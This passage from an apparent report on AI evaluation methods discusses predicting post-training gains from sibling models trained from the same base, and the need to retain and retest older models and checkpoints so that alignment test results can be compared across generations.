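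Earlier models are more informative when they were trained from the same base model as the new run. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) examined separate reinforcement learning runs from the same base models and tried to predict which problems each run would learn to solve. The gains of one existing model from a different family of runs predicted the new run's gains better than anything measured in the base model. The correlation was higher by 0.16 for one base model and 0.17 for the other, and the existing model gave the better prediction for 17 of 18 runs. This method predicts ability on particular problems, and nobody has shown that the same approach works for generalization strategies. But it requires only a few dozen attempts per problem, and developers often train several models from one base.

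To compare models across generations, a developer has to keep the old models and test them again. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones because the tests, graders and policies have changed. When it updated some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it also ran GPT-6 Astra on the new versions. A developer who also kept the intermediate checkpoints from earlier runs could apply a new detector to them and compare its forecasts with the known behaviour of the final models.
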